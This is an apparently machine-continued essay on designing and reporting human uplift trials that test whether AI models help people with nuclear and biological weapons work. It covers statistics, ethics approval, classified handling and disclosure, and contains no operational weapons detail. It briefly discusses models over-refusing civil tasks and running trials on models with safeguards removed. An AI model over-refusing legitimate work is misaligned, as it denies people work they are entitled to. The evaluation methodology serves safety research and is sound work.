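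Researchers must also decide whether to keep the model's safeguards on. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, a model refused a request from half of the participants with AI access, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-up messages. A trial to judge a finished product should keep the safeguards on, but a trial to measure capability needs a version without them, supplied by the developer under controlled access. A model should rarely refuse genuinely civil tasks, so researchers should log every refusal and treat a large number as a sign that the trial is not measuring what they intended.

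The model version also has to stay fixed. One practitioner interviewed noticed the same public model refusing more often after an apparent update. If the model changes during a trial, participants who start at different times will have used different products. Researchers can ask the developer to guarantee one version for the length of the trial.

### Adding the model on its own

In a model-only arm, the model does the task without a participant. This helps explain a small uplift, which can mean that the model is weak or that people used it poorly.

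Suppose that 20% of controls complete a task, 30% of people with the model do, and the model alone succeeds in 60% of attempts. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but participants are getting far less from the model than it can provide, and better training might raise the uplift sharply with the same model. If the model alone succeeded in only 15% of attempts, poor use would be a much less likely explanation for the small uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found this kind of gap in practice, with the best models often doing better alone than novices did with models.

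The model-only arm costs little because it needs no recruits. The model should get the same instructions and files as the participants, since a prompt written by a physicist would include some of the physicist's skill. Graders should mark its answers mixed in with the participants' answers. The biology study ran each of four models ten times on its longest virology task and counted refusals as zero. Scoring refusals as zero suits a test of the finished product but understates capability, so a nuclear trial should also report the score without refusals.

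Ten runs of one model show how consistently it handles a task, but they are not equivalent to ten people because the same error may recur in every run. Adding tasks is usually more informative than adding runs.

### How many people a trial needs

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that there is no objective way to find the optimal size of an uplift study, although they prefer larger ones. That is reasonable if the aim is to observe how people work with models, but researchers who want to detect a difference of a stated size can calculate how many participants they need.

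The usual convention is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, or a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of the chosen size. If p₁ is the control arm's success rate and p₂ the treatment arm's, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 is the normal distribution value for a 5% significance level and 0.842 is the value for 80% power. If the success rate doubles from 6.6%, the control arm's rate in the Active Site trial, the bracket is 0.0616 + 0.1146 = 0.1762 and the squared difference is 0.00436. This gives 7.85 × 0.1762 / 0.00436, or about 320 people per arm.

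| Difference to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Success rises from 1% to 2% | about 2,320 |
| Success rises from 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| Success rises from 6.6% to 13.2% | about 320 |
| Success rises from 80% to 90% | about 200 |
| Average score rises by 0.2 standard deviations | about 390 |
| Average score rises by 0.5 standard deviations | about 63 |

In the top row, where only 1% of controls can do the task, the floor effect raises the required sample to over 4,600 people in total. The studies discussed in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had a median of 110 participants, and the largest had nearly 5,000.

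The table's sample sizes also hold only if marking is perfect. With the error rates from the earlier grading example, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 870 people per arm instead of 430.

A graded score needs far fewer people because every participant contributes information, including those who fail. But a score is harder to interpret, since two plans half a standard deviation apart might both be useless. Experts also have to mark every answer on a fine scale.

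### Why the largest laboratory trial was too small

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the treatment arm would complete the core sequence. They calculated that 90% power would require about 75 participants per arm, using a one-sided test, which needs fewer participants than a two-sided test. The calculation was sound for the assumed rates, which turned out to be wrong.

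The researchers had used pilot simulations to build up the control group's expected success rate from the separate tasks. They expected 53% of controls to succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. The cell culture estimate was almost right, but the other two were more than three times the actual rates.

With a true control success rate of 6.6% and 76 people per arm, a two-sided test has only about a 28% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. For 80% power, the model would have had to raise the rate to about 22%. Using a one-sided test, the researchers calculated 73% power if the model tripled the odds of success, which would mean a rate of about 17.5%.

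A nuclear trial could easily repeat this mistake, and a small pilot would be of only limited help in avoiding it. If 2 of 30 pilot participants succeed without a model, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 21%. Detecting a doubling would take about 1,140 people per arm if the true rate is 2%, and 73 if it is 21%. The researchers could instead check the combined success rate partway through the trial, without looking at the arms separately, and recruit more people if it is too low.

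The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. Righetti says in the METR essay that most of the costs were fixed, so each additional participant may cost less than that.

### Skilled participants and the ceiling

Trained physicists pose the opposite problem, because a high success rate among controls limits how much improvement the trial can show. If 80% of controls succeed, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25, even if everyone with the model succeeds. An increase from 80% to 90% would halve the number of failures but give a risk ratio of only 1.125, and detecting it would take about 200 physicists per arm.

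Repeating the Livermore experiment on this scale is not feasible. Twenty teams per arm, at three person-years each, would take 120 person-years and could detect only a change about as large as one from 50% to 90%. Adding people to each team would not help, because a team produces one result regardless of its size.

Shorter tasks with a measured completion time are much more practical. If about two-thirds of physicists finish a task in 0.6 to 1.65 times the typical time, detecting a 20% saving in time would take about 79 people per arm, and detecting a 1.4-fold increase in speed would take about 35. These figures hold only if nearly everyone finishes.

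Comparing completion times only among participants who finish can mislead. If AI enables some slower people to finish, the finishers with AI and those without it no longer have the same mix of ability. This could affect the results of Aguirre and colleagues, who found that among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technically trained people 1.4 times as fast. Neither figure was statistically significant.

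Differences in ability between experts matter less if each expert works once with the model and once without it, on matched tasks and in random order. If each person's two scores correlate at 0.5, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 32 people in total, compared with 126 in a trial with two separate arms. This design is attractive because experts are scarce, provided that the tasks are equally hard and little learning carries over from the first task to the second.

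Recruiting from university departments creates another difficulty, because colleagues in different arms may share information. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests cluster randomization, which assigns whole groups to one arm. This reduces leakage between arms, but each person provides less information because colleagues resemble each other. With 10 people per department and 5% of the variation in scores lying between departments, the number of people needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would then take about 91 people per arm instead of 63.

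Comparing novices with experts in one trial needs even more participants. If the trial has equal numbers of each, detecting a difference between their uplifts takes four times as many people as detecting an overall uplift of the same size. Aguirre and colleagues found a gap of 13 points between novices and trained participants. Even with only two equal skill groups, a trial of 157 people could have a margin of error of about 30 points either way on such a gap. A team with limited funds should study one population with enough participants to measure its uplift well.

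### What milestones add

Milestones are useful when few people finish, but a badly chosen one saves nothing.

In a hypothetical task with four independent stages, controls have a 50% chance of passing each stage and people with the model have a 60% chance. All four stages are completed by 6.25% of controls (0.5⁴) and 13% of people with the model (0.6⁴). Detecting that difference requires about 300 people per arm. Using the first stage as the only outcome would require more, about 385 per arm, to detect the rise from 50% to 60%.

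The trial needs fewer people if everybody attempts all four stages and is scored on how many they pass. With an average of 2.0 stages passed in one arm and 2.4 in the other, about 97 people per arm are enough. If the same people tend to pass several stages, each extra stage adds less information, and a correlation of 0.3 between stages raises the number to about 183 per arm.

This design requires a correct starting point for each stage, so that a person who failed the second can still attempt the third. Researchers can hand out worked solutions to the earlier stages of a civil task, but for a weapons task those solutions would be hazardous. Gupta and colleagues kept the stages separate differently, by having graders judge each part of a plan as if all the earlier parts had succeeded.

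Counting completed stages also changes what the trial measures, because a model might help people through three easy stages but not the one that decides whether the work succeeds. In the cyber trial, uplift for novices was strongest on the first questions of each attack, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Such early help would raise the count even if nobody finished. Researchers should therefore publish results for each stage separately and keep full completion as a secondary outcome, however few people achieve it.

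### Ruling out a harmful effect

A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that a model is safe, because a small trial may miss a large effect. To claim safety, researchers need to set a margin before the trial, which is the smallest uplift that would be unacceptable. They can claim to have ruled out a harmful effect only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below that margin.

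Gupta and colleagues used their margin for the opposite purpose, calling a statistically significant increase material only if it was at least that large. Under that rule, a trial with too few people will usually find no material uplift, whereas under the stricter rule it cannot reassure anyone, which gives a developer a reason to run a larger trial.

If the control rate is 6.6% and the model has no effect, ruling out an uplift of 10 percentage points with 80% power takes about 97 people per arm, and ruling out 5 points takes about 390. The interval in the Active Site trial reached 6.9 points, which would rule out an uplift of 10 points but not 5.

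The trial needs many more people if the model has a small real effect. If the model adds 2 percentage points and the margin is 5, the trial has to detect a gap of only 3 points, which takes about 1,220 people per arm. Graded scores again require fewer people. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, ruling out a one-point gain takes about 63 people per arm if the model has no effect.

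Someone has to decide how much uplift is too much, because that margin can't be calculated from statistics alone. A developer has an interest in a large margin, so a government or an independent panel should set it and explain in writing why a smaller effect would be tolerable. Justifying a margin is particularly hard with graded scores, which do not correspond to any known level of danger.

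## Approving, running and publishing a trial

A trial needs people outside the research team to approve it, host it and decide how much the team may publish. Biologists have arrangements that work for this, and researchers running a nuclear trial could copy many of them. They would mainly need to add a security review, because participants may write something the government considers secret.

### How the biologists did it

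Two main outside bodies oversaw the 153-person trial at Active Site. An institutional review board, an ethics committee that protects research participants, approved the plan and every later change to it. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, weighed the risks of publishing and authorized publication. Hong and colleagues report that two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, but their seats on the board gave them a say in whether the results were published. In a nuclear trial, people with no stake in the result should make that decision.

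The team registered its primary endpoint before participants began. It registered a detailed analysis plan later, while the trial was under way but before the analysts knew who was in which arm. The researchers could therefore replace the statistical test they had originally planned, which is unreliable when very few people succeed, without knowing which arm the change would favour. They based the random assignment on numbers that an American standards agency broadcasts publicly, and announced beforehand which broadcast they would use, so an auditor can check that nobody steered the ablest people into one arm. A secret trial could do the same, since the check does not require seeing participants' work.

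In his essay for METR, Righetti says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, because they had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants. He thinks a shortage of skilled staff, especially in operations, is a bigger barrier than money, since two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But a developer can rerun a benchmark on a new model without recruiting anyone, so this comparison understates the relative cost of trials. Righetti responds that models beat most benchmarks within months, after which the benchmarks can no longer show that a model is less capable than an expert. He helped run the trial and uses the essay to recruit for Active Site, so he has an interest in seeing more trials, but he also knows first-hand what this one required. A nuclear trial would be even harder to staff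 if it needed people with security clearances.

### Hazards that the trial itself creates

Active Site chose unconnected tasks. Participants worked with harmless bacteria, a harmless virus, an unrelated piece of RNA and human cells that had tested negative for pathogens, so completing every task would not have produced anything dangerous. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which a task is unsafe if its harmless materials become hazardous when combined, even if combining them is not part of the instructions.

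This rule excludes many nuclear tasks when it is applied to information. Researchers could split a weapons problem into parts and give each part to a different person, but the research team would still have all the parts. If the trial went well, the team would also have the best attempts of dozens of able people, with grades showing which answers were poor.

Participants who spend weeks on a weapons problem with a capable model also leave with knowledge that no debriefing can remove, and the most informative trial would recruit the people best able to use it. Screening would exclude some unsuitable people, but nobody can predict what a participant will do in ten years. Civil tasks avoid most of this danger, provided that any training in using models also uses only civil examples. Participants given a model without safeguards can ask it about anything, so staff need to supervise the sessions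 and have the authority to stop them.

Copies of the work are another hazard. Active Site kept participants' notebooks on Google Drive and recorded their computer use with monitoring software, which was reasonable for harmless work. In a nuclear trial, one sensitive answer could end up in a notebook, the developer's logs, the monitoring records and several backups. Classification officials need to review the notes, logs and results from both arms, because participants without a model can also write something sensitive. The researchers should agree with these officials on where to store everything before the first session.

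A trial with civil tasks needs much less of this, but a participant may still stray from the task. If that happens, staff should know whom to call and how to isolate the files, and they should not email copies to ask for advice.

### What participants must agree to

Informed consent means that people agree to take part after learning what it involves. Volunteers at Active Site could leave at any time without penalty and keep their pay for the hours they had worked. A nuclear volunteer could also stop working, but might not be free to take the notes home or talk about them. The consent form for a trial that might produce sensitive work should therefore explain that:

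- staff will record what participants type, and the developer, graders or officials may read it;
- officials may keep participants' notes and restrict what they can say about them, even if they used only public sources;
- leaving the trial will not erase these records or end any duty of secrecy;
- participants may never learn how well they did.

The Department of Energy's *Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2026) sets further conditions for classified research that the department supports or conducts. The consent form must state that the project is classified, what that means and which parts it affects. The ethics board must also decide whether potential participants need to see classified information before they can give valid consent. If it decides they do, the trial can use only participants with clearances.

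Approval takes longer under these rules. The full ethics board must review the project, with no expedited route, and a senior department official must then approve it. One board member must come from outside the government and hold a clearance. Any member who objects to an approval can appeal to the senior official, then to the Secretary of Energy, and finally to the White House science office or the Director of National Intelligence.

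It may be unclear at first whether a trial counts as classified research, because unclassified questions can lead to classified answers. The Department of Energy's *Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2019), since replaced by the current order, required advance notice of any project involving "the generation or use of classified information". A trial of this kind is more likely to generate classified information than to use it. If a trial asks about weapons, the safest course is to get it approved as classified research from the beginning. Seeking that approval after a participant has written something sensitive would be too late to obtain proper consent.

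Consent is simpler when the tasks are civil, but participants should still know that they are contributing to a study of weapons risk. Someone willing to calculate the shielding for an X-ray room may object to helping with such a study. Telling people the purpose could put some off and change how hard others work, but participants in both arms would hear the same explanation, and hiding the purpose would deny them a choice they might care about.

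### Who should host the trial

| | Government laboratory | Developer with a government partner | Independent group using civil tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to graders | Best for weapons questions | Good while the partnership lasts | Good for civil questions, none for secret ones |
| Independence | Separate from the developer, but not from the government | Weakest, because the developer tests its own product | Strongest, if developers do not control the money or publication |
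| Speed | Slow, because of extra approvals and reviews | Early access to models, but government review causes delay | Quick approval, but often no access before release |
| Publication | Probably totals only | Only what both partners allow | Nearly everything |

The Los Alamos biology pilot shows that a weapons laboratory can host an uplift trial. The laboratory's own review board approved the pilot, and ten employees took part. Employees are convenient participants, but they may find it hard to refuse their employer. The 2019 order generally barred supervisors on a research team from recruiting their own staff, a sensible rule for any host. The main drawback of using a weapons laboratory is the difficulty of publishing, since reviewers still black out much of what Livermore's physicists wrote in the 1960s.

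A developer can supply an unreleased model, switch off its safeguards and keep the version fixed, but it has a commercial interest in the result. Its government partner may also withdraw for reasons unrelated to the trial, as Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration showed. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three were not expected to be published because of commercial or security concerns. A partnership between a developer and a weapons agency would have both concerns. One practitioner said that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, although researchers who depend on a developer may struggle to get such terms. Researchers should settle publication rights before the trial, when the developer does not yet know whether it will like the result.

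An independent group using civil tasks needs only ordinary ethics review. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that American law may not require such review for research without federal funding, but they recommend it anyway to show that the work is legitimate. The group's results will be the easiest to check, though they will also be the hardest to apply to weapons.

An independent group seems the best host for the main trial, because a finding will not resolve much if outsiders cannot examine it. If the results on civil tasks were worrying, a government laboratory could then run a smaller classified study. The developer should provide the model and technical help, but should not choose the tasks or control publication.

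### Keeping up with new models

Developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release, according to Righetti's February 2026 essay for METR. A rigorous trial takes longer than that, so he proposes running a large trial about every six months to check the benchmarks.

Even this schedule involves long waits. Suppose trials start each January and July, run for eight weeks and need another month for analysis. A model released just after the January trial began would wait almost six months for the next trial and three more for the results, or about nine months. If releases were spread evenly over the year, the average wait would be six months. A three-month security review would raise the longest wait to about twelve months and the average to nine, by which time the developer might have replaced the model.

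Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the safeguards are adjustable. This argument applies to a group without fissile material, which can do little with a few months of extra help. It is weaker for a state programme, which could save a model's answers and use them for years after the developer tightens the safeguards.

He also urges developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters for weapons-related conversations probably took months to develop. Starting early might save more time than speeding up the trial.

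Teams can speed up trials in several ways. Once a team has recruited participants, adding another model is fairly easy, though a separate estimate for each model requires a separate arm. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents as stand-in participants in pilots. Agents could find faulty instructions cheaply, but would not reliably show how people behave. A nuclear team could also get its storage, consent forms and review procedure approved once, then reuse them with new tasks.

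### What a partly secret report must disclose

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range of options for public disclosure, from complete silence to detailed reporting. One is to announce that a review took place and give only its purpose, its dates and the developer involved. The public would then know that the model was reviewed, but not what the review found.

A trial can describe its methods without publishing its questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows a developer to leave hazardous details out of its report if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about them. For a nuclear trial, the body would need staff with security clearances and should not be the organization hosting the trial. The standard also accepts a heavily redacted sample question if readers can still see how complex the task was. A similarly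 difficult question about civil nuclear technology might show this more safely.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also refers to a limit on redactions proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Under his proposal, a developer could redact findings for reasons such as security or commercial confidentiality, but not simply because they were unfavourable. Readers cannot enforce this rule by themselves, because they cannot tell from a redaction why it was made. Researchers should therefore register, before the trial starts, a list of what they will publish whatever the result, so that readers can tell if anything is missing.

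The list should include at least the following:

- Participants: their number, training and recruitment, and whether they work for the host. Without this, readers could mistake a finding of no uplift among experts who hardly needed help for reassurance about everyone else.
- Arms: what each group could use, how people were assigned and how long they had. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week. Leaving out the control arm's resources could hide an unfairly weak comparison, or one in which the controls also had AI help.
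- Model versions: the exact models, any changes during the trial, and which safeguards were on. A low score may otherwise reflect refusals instead of a lack of ability. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, also asks whether developers tested earlier versions without reporting the results. If they did, the published trial may be the most flattering of several.
- Endpoint type: whether the main outcome was a knowledge score, an expert's estimate, a completed task or a time, and when the researchers chose it. This need not reveal the task. Omitting it could disguise a quiz as a test of practical ability, or hide a switch to whichever outcome gave the preferred answer.
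- Grader agreement: how many people marked each answer, what qualified them, whether they knew the arms, and how often they agreed before discussion. A single confident score can hide a panel that was evenly split.
- Missing data: how many people dropped out of each arm, and how many answers the security reviewers removed. Suppose that 10 of 100 people succeed with the model and 5 of 100 without it. If reviewers remove six successful answers from the treatment arm and one from the control arm, the success rates become 4 of 94 and 4 of 99, and the uplift almost vanishes. The researchers should count successes inside the secure facility before anyone removes an answer.
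- Uncertainty: a confidence interval for the main result, and the smallest effect that the trial could reliably detect. "No significant uplift" may otherwise conceal a trial that was too small to find a large effect.
- Conflicts of interest: who paid, who chose the tasks and who could block publication. The formal statement in the paper by Hong and colleagues declares no competing interests. Other parts of the paper disclose that an industry body helped fund the trial and had a seat on the board that authorized publication, and that staff from six AI developers helped with its design and operations. None of this shows that the result was biased, but a reader who saw only the formal statement would not know to ask.
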